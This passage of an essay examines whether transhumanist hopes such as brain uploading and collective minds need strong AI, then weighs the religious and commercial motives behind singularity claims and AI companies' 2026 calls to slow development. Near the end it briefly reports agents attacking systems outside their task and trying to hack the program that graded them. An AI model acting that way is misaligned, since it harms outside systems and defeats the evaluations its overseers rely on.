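- Scanning: technicians preserve the brain, cut it into extremely thin slices and record them under a microscope. Experts at a workshop that Sandberg and Bostrom drew on thought this would take a resolution of about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). The slicing destroys the brain. Kurzweil has suggested sending in huge numbers of tiny robots instead, but nobody can build them yet.
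- Translation: software traces every cell from slice to slice, finds the synapses where cells connect, identifies the types of cell and estimates how each one behaves.
- Simulation: a computer takes this information as its starting point and works out, moment by moment, how the cells affect one another. The upload also needs a body, which could be a robot or part of a virtual world.

The plan depends on scale separation, Sandberg and Bostrom's assumption that the brain has a level below which a simple summary can replace the finer detail. Similarly, an emulator for an old games console tracks the bits in the console's memory and ignores the electrons, because the game doesn't depend on individual electrons. Most of the workshop's participants expected the brain's level to lie around the electrical and chemical behaviour of parts of neurons. If the brain has no such level, whole brain emulation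 is not feasible.

The engineers would need to know a brain's parts and how those parts affect each other, but not how the brain produces intelligence, much as a monk could copy a Greek manuscript accurately without knowing Greek. Uploading therefore doesn't require anyone to have built human-level AI first. A successful upload of a capable person would come close to human-level AI, since it could do whatever intellectual work that person did.

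### How far brain emulation has got

According to Zanichelli and colleagues, by 2025 researchers had complete wiring maps for only a few very small animals, chiefly a worm and the fruit fly. The largest human sample mapped in that detail was a cubic millimetre of cortex, less than a millionth of the brain. People had fully checked only 104 of the sample's roughly 16,000 cells.

The cost of mapping a neuron had fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm map to about $100 for young zebrafish. At $100 each, mapping the roughly 86 billion neurons of a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200 to $300 million and human checking another $7 to $21 billion. Newer AI methods make far fewer errors, and Zanichelli and colleagues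 say these methods bring the cost of checking down to about the cost of imaging. Ordinary AI is therefore already helping with the translation stage.

A wiring map shows which cells connect, but researchers still can't reliably work out from it how the cells behave. They also need recordings from living brains, and nobody has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons simultaneously at single-cell resolution.

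Work on fruit flies shows how much is missing. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems presented a model of 139,255 fly neurons that makes a simulated body walk and groom itself. This fly can't form memories because the model has no rules for changing its connections, as Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) explains. In September, programmers made a newly released map of over 166,000 neurons from a male fly run the video game Doom, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. Another virtual fly seemed to play the rhythm game Beat Saber, but its creator said that it was trained on one track and couldn't play others. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, writes that nobody has uploaded a fly and that virtual fly brains are not conscious.

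The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that a Stanford University team wants to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 volunteers. Such imaging can't pick out single neurons, so this "digital twin" would be more like the model trained on a diary than like an upload.

Häggström repeats a tentative forecast that the technology for uploading might exist around the middle of the century, and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also puts human brain emulation a few decades away. In 2021 Häggström was confident that uploading would not arrive within 10 years, and the only exception he could think of was that a superintelligent AI might develop it. Advanced AI could therefore hasten uploading, as it could hasten a treatment for ageing, but when uploading arrives is a separate question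 from whether an upload would have a mind.

### Whether an upload would have a mind

Sandberg and Bostrom list several levels of success for an emulation. At one level, it behaves enough like a particular person to take over that person's job. They think this requires no strong metaphysical assumptions. At the next level, the emulation has experiences. This requires multiple realizability, which means that the same mental state can occur in different materials.

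If an upload on an ordinary computer has a mind, then running a program is enough to produce one. This is very close to the strong AI thesis, but Searle's definition also says that the program explains how people understand things, and a team could copy a brain without explaining anything. It might also be that an upload has a mind only on special hardware, with artificial neurons that physically act on each other as real ones do. Searle could accept that, because such hardware would do more than run a program. But most people who hope to be uploaded want to travel as files and run on whatever computer is available, so they need the central claim of strong AI to be true.

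People had put information about restaurants into Schank's program, the one Searle first attacked. A brain emulation instead contains rules about voltages and synapses, and any information it has about hamburgers is spread across a huge number of connections, as it was in the original brain. An accurate emulation could also learn, and could answer questions that no programmer had foreseen. These differences make it easier to believe that the emulation understands something, but Searle's objection doesn't depend on them, which is why he thought he could use his water pipes example to answer the proposal to simulate a whole brain.

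The size of the program does affect how far anyone should trust their intuitions about it. On Kurzweil's estimate of 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, a man who did one calculation a second would take more than 600 million years, roughly as long as animals have existed, to simulate one second of brain activity. In an exchange that Häggström recounts, Douglas Hofstadter and Daniel Dennett accused Searle of glossing over such orders of magnitude. The scale doesn't show that the process would understand anything, but it does make picturing a man in a room a poor way to find out.

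The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci argues that consciousness is a biological phenomenon, so a theory of it has to be neurobiological. Häggström replies that brains are also material objects and computing devices, so someone could just as well conclude that all matter is conscious, or that the right computation is enough for consciousness. This is a good reply to Pigliucci, but it doesn't settle whether consciousness requires biology.

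Häggström's own argument starts with a friend called Johan. If Johan lifted off the top of his skull and revealed electronics, Häggström would still think Johan was conscious, because he has always judged this by how Johan speaks and behaves. He admits this is far from a proof. People sometimes change their minds when they learn what produces a behaviour, for instance when a friendly voice on the telephone turns out to be a recording. But an emulation is harder to dismiss than a recording, because it responds to new situations through the same pattern of internal steps as the original brain.

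An upload's own word wouldn't settle whether it is conscious, because an accurate emulation of someone who says "I am conscious" will say so too, whether or not it is. Häggström expects that the philosophical worries may come to seem silly once enough uploads have said they feel fine. People might well stop worrying, but these reports would give them no better evidence than before.

He also favours giving uploads the benefit of the doubt, following Sandberg's principle that people should assume an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original. This is sensible advice on how to treat an upload, since treating a conscious being as a thing would be terrible. But for someone deciding whether to let technicians slice up a healthy brain, it is safer to assume that the upload won't be conscious, because the serious mistake in that case is to assume that it will be when it won't.

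### Whether the upload would be the same person

Even a conscious upload might be someone new who merely remembers the original person's life. Häggström approaches this problem by imagining teleportation. A scanner in Gothenburg destroys a traveller's body and sends a description of it to New York, where a machine builds an identical one. He distinguishes two senses of survival. In the weaker sense, the traveller survives if someone later has his personality and memories, allowing for the usual changes over a few days. In the stronger sense, that person must also meet whatever further condition makes him really the traveller.

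Häggström says he has no good idea what the further condition could be. He thinks that unless somebody gives a good argument for one, we should drop it and accept that the traveller survives.

Critics usually object by imagining a better scanner that leaves the original unharmed. The traveller is then still in Gothenburg, and the man in New York seems to be a copy. Killing the man in Gothenburg wouldn't turn the copy into him. Pigliucci finds this conclusive, but Häggström answers that a person could survive in two bodies. The difficulty with this answer is that if both men are the traveller, they should be the same person as each other, yet one may be eating breakfast while the other is asleep. Häggström could avoid this difficulty by following the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued that strict identity is not what matters in survival.

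The most obvious candidate for the further condition is that a person's body must follow an unbroken path through space and time. Häggström objects that, according to physics, elementary particles have no individual identities. He also quotes Kurzweil, who compares himself to the pattern water makes as it rushes past rocks. The pattern persists although the water keeps changing. These points show that a person doesn't have to keep the same particles, but not that the path is unimportant, since the pattern in the stream never stops in one place and starts again in another. Still, anyone who thinks the path matters has to explain why.

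Häggström's view also has consequences that many people will find hard to accept. The economist Robin Hanson has described a future economy in which copies of uploads do most of the work, each lasting only a few hours. Hanson compares such a copy to a man at a party who has drunk so much that he will remember none of it tomorrow. Häggström thinks the comparison is right, at least for copies who share his view of survival. Someone who would be horrified to learn at lunchtime that they were such a copy probably believes that survival requires more than the continued existence of a similar person with most of the same memories.

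Häggström adds that safe teleportation wouldn't prove that uploading is safe, because survival might require being made of the same kind of material. So even if strong AI were true and every upload were conscious, everyone who had been uploaded could be dead.

### What this means for the extropian version

One part of the extropian version, the hope of living on as a conscious program on an ordinary computer, does require strong AI. Strong AI alone wouldn't fulfill that hope, because the technology also has to work and the upload has to be the same person as the original.

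Uploading could still serve other purposes if strong AI were false. Häggström mentions people with an incurable disease who might upload so that the upload could raise their children. If the upload behaved exactly as they would have, the children might be well looked after even if it felt nothing. Hanson's economy could also run even if no one in it were conscious, though there would then be little reason to think it improved anyone's life.

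Someone can also choose uploading without believing in strong AI, as long as they think it might be true. Suppose a woman gives herself a one in ten chance of surviving the procedure as a conscious being. She would be foolish to let it destroy her brain if she were 30 and healthy, but she might reasonably take the chance if she had a week to live.

Kornwachs's "no" is therefore correct for the rest of the extropian programme but wrong for the form of uploading that most of its supporters want.

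### What does the thinking in a collective mind

Kornwachs is vaguer about the noosphere version, saying that strong AI "may play a role, but not necessarily". He groups several ideas under this version that differ in what does the thinking.

In Teilhard's noosphere, living human brains do all the thinking, even after they have merged into one mind. Machines at most carry messages between the brains, so no program needs to have a mind.

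Collective minds are still connected to strong AI. In 1978 the philosopher Ned Block imagined the people of China linked by radio, with each person doing the job of one neuron. If the country as a whole then had a mind, its organisation would have produced it, whatever the parts were made of. Someone who believes in a collective consciousness for this reason would find it hard to deny that a computer with the same organisation could have a mind, and so should find strong AI plausible too. This argument may not apply to Teilhard, who identified the Omega Point with Christ and so didn't rely on organisation alone.

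Vernadsky's noosphere doesn't need a collective mind. Living things transformed the chemistry of the earth's surface, and he expected human thought to transform the living world just as drastically. A farmer who drains a marsh contributes to this without joining a collective mind. Kornwachs says that Teilhard later adapted the idea, but Vernadsky credited the word "noosphere" to Teilhard's friend Édouard Le Roy. AI could be another tool by which human thought changes the planet, but it would only have to work well for that purpose.

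The Gaia hypothesis of James Lovelock and Lynn Margulis treats the earth's living things as a single system that keeps the planet fit for life. In 1983 Lovelock and Andrew Watson used a model planet where only black and white daisies grow to show that this requires no thought or intention. When the planet gets too hot, white daisies spread and reflect more sunlight, which cools it. When it gets too cold, black daisies spread and warm it. This keeps the temperature fairly steady.

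Kornwachs complains that later writers turned Gaia into a conscious being that punishes people for ecological sins. He cites a remark, credited to the biologist Ernst Mayr, that there can be a herd of healthy sheep but no healthy herd of sheep. Strong AI has no role in the daisy version. In *Novacene* (2019), Lovelock predicted that superintelligent machines would help to keep the planet cool for their own sake. This was an addition to the hypothesis, and the machines would need ability rather than understanding.

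Francis Heylighen's global brain is the idea closest to present technology. In his account, the internet connects more and more people and devices, and a collective intelligence emerges that gradually takes over tasks in communication and government. In 1996 Heylighen and Johan Bollen proposed that the web could learn somewhat like a brain, by strengthening the links people often follow. People and software share the thinking, as they do in Vinge's networks.

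In 1996 people did nearly all of the global brain's thinking. AI systems now write, answer questions and carry out research, so the software's share has grown. If software eventually did all the thinking, whether the global brain understood anything would depend on strong AI, but whether it governed well would not. Kornwachs's phrase "may play a role" fits this case better than the others.

### Tipler's Omega Point

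Kornwachs also cites Tipler's *The Physics of Immortality* (1994). Tipler borrowed the name "Omega Point" from Teilhard but used it for a different idea. He expects intelligent life to spread throughout the universe and, when the universe eventually collapses, to draw unlimited computing power from the collapse. That would be enough to simulate every possible human being, including everyone who has ever died. Astronomers have since found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, which counts against a collapse.

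Tipler treats the human soul as a program that runs on the brain, so for him an exact simulation of a dead person is that person, alive again. His argument depends on this view, which is the central claim of strong AI. If it is false, the computers at the end of time will contain only perfect imitations of the dead. His scheme also makes the problem of identity worse than uploading does. Uploading starts from a scan of the person's brain, while Tipler's computers would have no record of the person and would recreate them by running through all the possibilities.

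Tipler's version therefore requires strong AI, so "may play a role" is too weak. His scenario is closer to uploading on a cosmic scale than to a collective mind, because the people he wants to bring back remain individuals.

| Idea | What does the thinking | Does it need strong AI? | Do individuals remain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teilhard's noosphere | Connected human minds | No | Disputed |
| Vernadsky's noosphere | People | No | Yes |
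| Gaia | Nothing has to | No | Yes |
| Heylighen's global brain | People and software | Only if software alone must understand | Yes, so far |
| Tipler's Omega Point | Computers running simulated people | Yes | Yes |

### Whether merging counts as transhumanism

The Gaia hypothesis is not a form of transhumanism, because it describes how the planet already works, not a way to improve anyone's life. A collective mind that absorbs its members is harder to classify. Kornwachs reads Teilhard as describing such a mind. In this reading, Teilhard sees the individual personality as the source of evil and sin, and promises salvation through its dissolution.

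That would be a strange goal for an extropian. More's principles include independent thinking and continual self-improvement, and neither would be possible after the merger because no separate selves would remain. People who no longer existed as individuals would gain nothing from the merger, even if the new organism were wiser and happier than any human being. The merger would therefore fail to meet More's definition for the same reason as replacement by machines.

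Teilhard would have rejected this description of his view. He held that "union differentiates", meaning that people united in the right way become more fully themselves, as musicians may in a good orchestra. If he was right, individuals survive in the noosphere and benefit from it. A transhumanist could then welcome it, but it wouldn't be the end of human individuals that Kornwachs describes.

People can be closely connected and still remain individuals. Someone who edits an online encyclopaedia adds to a shared store of knowledge but keeps private memories and opinions. Bostrom counts making groups smarter among transhumanist aims, and the global brain could do that without merging its members into one mind.

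Häggström's weaker sense of survival gives us a way to tell when a connection between minds has gone too far. In this sense, a person survives if there is still someone with their character and memories afterwards. By this test, a person could survive uploading, which destroys the brain, but not a merger in which everyone came to share the same thoughts, even if every brain stayed alive.

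## Religious and commercial motives behind the argument

Teilhard identified his collective mind with Christ, and Tipler wanted computers to raise the dead. Kornwachs thinks similar hopes, along with money, also motivate the chain argument. After setting out the argument, he says he suspects it "covers some hidden interest" and spends much of the rest of his chapter looking for that interest.

He infers too quickly that the irrationality he sees in the promises made for AI must have a psychological source. People also make bad promises when they haven't thought far enough ahead.

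### A coincidence in time

Kornwachs's first piece of evidence is that people were discussing strong AI, the singularity and transhumanism while neuroscientists and philosophers were denying free will and calling the self an illusion. Others described human beings as machines, as Minsky did when he called the brain a "meat machine". If the timing is not a coincidence, Kornwachs says, we could guess that interests lie behind these discussions.

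He doesn't explain whose interests the denial of free will would serve. Perhaps he means that it would suit anyone who sells machines, because replacing people with better machines seems less of a loss if people are only machines themselves.

The timing is weak evidence for this. Both debates went on for decades, and any two debates that each last 40 years within the same 60-year period must overlap for at least 20. Advances in computing and brain research could also have encouraged both debates without anyone planning it. Philosophers such as Spinoza denied free will centuries before computers existed. More's extropian principles also include self-direction, which would be an odd choice for a movement that profited from denying free will.

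### Salvation and digitalism

Kornwachs finds two religious ideas of redemption in writing about the singularity. In the first, a future reign frees everybody from their burdens, like the thousand-year kingdom in the Book of Revelation. In singularity writing, machines bring either an apocalypse or a paradise. In the second, each person lives on after death with their memories and character intact, as uploading would let individuals do without pain. He also counts Marx's classless society as a secular paradise, so by his account the pattern doesn't depend on computers.

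Kornwachs links these hopes to "digitalism", a term from a slightly ironic article by the technology writer Kevin Kelly. Digitalism has two dogmas: that computation can describe everything that exists, and that everything that exists is a computer. Someone who believes both can regard the body as a faulty device and the mind as software worth saving. Kornwachs calls this a degenerate theology. His most literal example is Way of the Future, an organisation that the engineer Anthony Levandowski founded in 2015 to develop and promote a god based on AI.

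The second dogma doesn't follow from the first. An accountant can describe a bakery entirely in figures, but that doesn't mean the bakery is made of figures. Strong AI doesn't require either dogma, since a mind could be a program even if a river is not. Kornwachs himself says transhumanism isn't necessarily connected with digitalism. He also mentions that the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker had no religious purpose when he tried to build quantum mechanics out of yes-or-no alternatives.

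A resemblance to religion doesn't by itself discredit a hope, because religions have promised most of what people want. People prayed for protection from smallpox long before a vaccine provided it. The resemblance matters more when it explains beliefs that the evidence doesn't support, such as certainty about the date of the singularity or the idea that believers only have to wait.

### More's warning about a "Future Rapture"

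Max More worried about those beliefs. In his 2002 exchange with Kurzweil, he warned that the singularity was especially likely to attract people looking for salvation. He was thinking of Christians who expect a "rapture", in which God suddenly takes the saved to a better place. He thought the danger was greatest if people expected the singularity at a specific time and as the inevitable result of other people's work, and he called such people "Passive Singularitarians". He wrote that even Vinge, whom he admired, came "dangerously close to encouraging a belief in a Future Rapture" by writing that the old rules might vanish in the blink of an eye.

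More's account of his own life partly supports Kornwachs. As a teenager he was interested in psychic phenomena, but he gave up both that interest and traditional religion as he learned more science. "With those paths to any form of transcendence closed", he concluded that only science and technology could take people beyond their limits. So at least one founder of the movement wanted transcendence before he turned to technology to get it. But he also rejected the passivity he saw in religious hopes, and the surge he describes would take hard work and could fail.

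Kurzweil replied that the longing for salvation might not be irrational. Perhaps people have it "precisely to anticipate the Singularity", and religions have hijacked the singularity instead of the other way round. This explanation is hard to take seriously, because he doesn't say how a future event could have given people a longing thousands of years earlier. He did share More's dislike of passivity, since he thought technology could go badly wrong on the way to the singularity.

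### Is belief in a singularity a matter of faith?

In *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, Bringsjord and Bringsjord make the stronger charge that belief in a singularity within, say, a century is fideistic. They distinguish three views of when people should believe a claim that is "weighty and unseen", meaning that it concerns something momentous that nobody can yet observe. Rationalists demand a proof or at least a good argument, empiricists demand direct perception of the thing itself, and fideists think people should believe without evidence or even against it. They apply the third label because, in their view, the abstract arguments for such a singularity fail and the observable facts count against it. They say fideistic belief might be acceptable in religion, but not in science or engineering.

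Their example of an observable fact was that a bright toddler used ordinary language far better than any machine. That was a fair comparison in the early 2010s, but machines now hold long conversations and write research papers. By this standard, the evidence for a singularity is stronger than it was.

The framework also leaves little room for ordinary forecasting. A geologist who expects a major earthquake near a city within a century can't prove it or perceive it yet, but her belief isn't faith, because she can point to past earthquakes and to strain building up along the fault. Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion is weaker than hers, but he gives reasons for each premise and says what could prevent the outcome. Bringsjord and Bringsjord's charge fits people who are certain of a singularity whatever the evidence, but not everyone who thinks one is likely.

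### Who gains from the promise

Kornwachs considers the economic interests less hidden than the religious ones. People who expect a singularity promise that it will at least partly free humanity from disease, poverty and hard or boring work. The research needs funding long before then, and the promise helps to attract grants and investors and to sell products with "semi-smart" programs. Makers of computers and networks gain when customers replace their equipment, and employers gain when they can do without staff. He is most concerned about companies with near-monopolies in algorithms, data and hardware. They could gain power over governments and what politicians discuss by presenting AI as the inevitable way to a singularity.

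He also thinks researchers have a legitimate interest in understanding thinking, and that they can test ideas about it by trying to build something that thinks.

Presenting a change as inevitable helps to sell it, because customers then have only to decide whether to be early or late, and opposing it seems pointless. But Kornwachs shows only that people could gain from the chain argument, not that they believe it for that reason. The belief can also come first, since someone who expects AI to transform the world has a good reason to work on it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that he left biology for AI in 2014 because he thought AI would become the best way to find treatments. This is his own account, but people often choose careers for this kind of reason.

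Kornwachs proposes a modest remedy in which anyone who invents, produces, operates or disposes of a technology honestly discloses their interests, and society assesses the business models as well as the machines. Both would be good practice even if every forecast about AI were correct.

### What a motive can explain

Someone's motive for making a claim should affect how much we trust it. Suppose you think there is a 0.3 chance that a machine will be able to run a whole office within five years, and then a company that sells such machines announces that it will happen. If the company would have announced this nine times out of ten whether or not it was true, your estimate should stay at 0.3. If an independent engineer says the same thing, and she would say it nine times out of ten if it were true but only three times out of ten if it were false, your estimate should rise to about 0.56.

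Readers can check the steps of an argument without trusting the person who wrote it, so a writer's religious or commercial motives don't affect whether the argument is sound. The chain argument fails to show that transhumanism needs strong AI, and it would still fail if its writer had no such motives.

Motives can help explain why people accept a weak argument, and here the religious and commercial ones affect belief in different steps of the argument. A company needs machines that do the job, whether or not they understand it. A machine with a mind might even be bad for business, since its owner might not be entitled to switch it off. Commercial interests can therefore explain confident forecasts of human-level AI and rapid progress, but they give people little reason to believe the strong AI thesis.

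Someone who hopes for salvation by living on as an upload needs programs to be capable of having minds, and needs progress to be fast enough for the technology to arrive before they die. Companies benefit from this hope too, because a company that seems to be bringing about the next stage of evolution has a grander purpose than one that sells office software. These motives are a plausible reason why people present strong AI, a singularity and transhumanism together, although each claim needs its own evidence. This explanation is a conjecture, and Kornwachs doesn't test it against what believers or customers say.

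### Simon's charge against the critics

Herbert Simon charged that critics can't both warn of AI's dangers and call its aims impossible. Kornwachs connects this charge to Simon's dispute with the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum. Simon thought researchers could turn evidence about human thinking into general procedures for a computer. Weizenbaum thought behaviour in a psychological laboratory was too simple to support this.

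The two claims contradict each other only if the danger comes from achieving the aim. Alchemists, for example, could not turn lead into gold, but they could poison themselves with mercury while trying. Kornwachs says that nobody can predict or completely reconstruct what happens inside real neural networks, and this item on his list of limits points to a similar danger. He counts it as an objection to AI, but it is a better reason to expect accidents than weak machines.

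A critic may also be unsure whether machines will surpass people. Someone who gives a dangerous superintelligence a one in twenty chance can call it unlikely and still warn about it, just as people insure their houses against fires they don't expect. Kornwachs takes roughly this position, since he says nobody knows whether much better systems are possible. Simon's charge succeeds only against someone who is certain that machines can never surpass people but warns that they will.

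### The TESCREAL grouping

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, whose earlier writings as Philippe Verdoux defended a cautious transhumanism, have made a broader accusation than Kornwachs's. In 2023 they proposed the acronym TESCREAL for seven outlooks:

- Transhumanism
- Extropianism
- Singularitarianism
- modern Cosmism, which looks forward to intelligence spreading through the universe
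- Rationalism, here meaning an online community devoted to better reasoning, many of whose members worry about AI
- Effective Altruism, the attempt to do as much good as possible with limited resources
- Longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future

Gebru and Torres describe transhumanism and related ideologies as an overlapping bundle that grew out of twentieth-century eugenics. They compare the bundle to a secular religion in which AI brings either utopia or apocalypse. They argue that its supporters use the threat of extinction to justify expensive and harmful projects and to draw attention away from present harms such as biased algorithms.

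Several of the people Gebru and Torres grouped together have objected. Oliver Habryka, who runs the rationalist forum LessWrong, said he had been linked to cosmists without ever having met one. Ozy Brennan, writing in a magazine close to effective altruism, complained that Gebru and Torres treat different philosophies as a single movement and take thought experiments out of context. Hughes, the sociologist who surveyed transhumanists, and his co-author Eli Sennesh called the idea a left-wing conspiracy theory that combines outlooks with incompatible principles.

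Both sides are partly right. The same people often hold several of these views, but in the 2013 poll of IEET's readers, many supported transhumanism without singularitarianism. The link with eugenics is real in Huxley's case and is a good reason to ask who decides what counts as an improvement, but it doesn't show that someone who wants a treatment for ageing today shares Huxley's views.

The grouping also makes the accusation hard to test. Gebru and Torres think AI enthusiasts and people who fear AI serve the same project. If promoting AI and warning against it both count as evidence of the motive, it is unclear what could count as evidence against that motive. A better test is whether people who profit from AI are willing to give something up.

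### The companies ask for limits

The events of 2026 allow a test of this kind. In September, Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for AI companies to slow down. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack into the program that graded them.

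His second essay, published on 30 November, outlines legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. Recursive self-improvement drives an intelligence explosion. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next, and that the government could block training or releases. On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people.

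This is not what one would expect from Kornwachs's account. A company that sells AI as the inevitable way to a singularity has no obvious reason to ask for a law against getting there quickly. Warning that a product might escape human control can be good advertising, because it implies that the product is powerful, but advertisers don't usually ask the government to take the power to ban their product.

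Amodei, Altman and Brockman are asking for slower AI development, but they still intend to continue it, and some of the old language remains. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) called humanity's passage through powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable", although he also warned there against thinking about AI's risks in a "quasi-religious way". In his November essay, he says stopping or pausing is neither feasible nor desirable. Altman and Brockman call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

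Critics think the slower pace would benefit the companies. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. According to VandeHei and Allen, he argues that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of audits and evaluators, while businesses with many small custom models can't. If compliance cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in annual sales would spend 0.1 per cent of its sales on compliance, while one with $40 million would spend half.

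In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei is sincere but puts his commercial ambitions ahead of his worries. Karpf argues that every proposal in the September essay would benefit Anthropic, which was already ahead of its rivals, and that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". He also doubts that evaluators could stay independent while working beside much better-paid staff whose employer might hire them. Amodei himself wrote that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

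Other details of the November plan fit the charge of capture less well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that obeying the rules should not protect companies from lawsuits. A company seeking protection would want the opposite on both points. Anthropic has also accepted delays, putting back its release schedule and postponing the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. Amodei says the company has often given up revenue for its mission, while Mowshowitz finds that it sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't.

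The evidence from the companies' political spending is more mixed. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) reports over $180 million in donations from AI companies and their leaders to political groups before the midterm elections. Much of it funded opposing sides within the industry. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that OpenAI's president and investors funded a network called Leading the Future, while Amodei gave $1 million to its rival, Public First, which favours stricter rules. The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against a single candidate in New York.

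OpenAI's president, Brockman, signed the November call for limits. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, describes super PACs (groups that may spend unlimited sums on elections) backed by OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz as trying to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who push them. Brockman's money went to stopping actual rules, while the limits he endorsed were still only a proposal, though someone could consistently want one national standard and oppose fifty different state ones.

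The evidence favours Karpf's view that Amodei is really worried but acts on the worry mostly where doing so does his company little harm. If the warnings were only a sales pitch, he would have no reason to support stricter state laws or keep his company open to lawsuits. But the companies would have accepted more than a six-week delay and some lost revenue if safety came before everything else. The case for sincerity is weaker for OpenAI's leaders, who have asked for limits while the company's president paid to fight some. A binding law would be a better test, since it would show whether the companies still support limits once they have to obey them.
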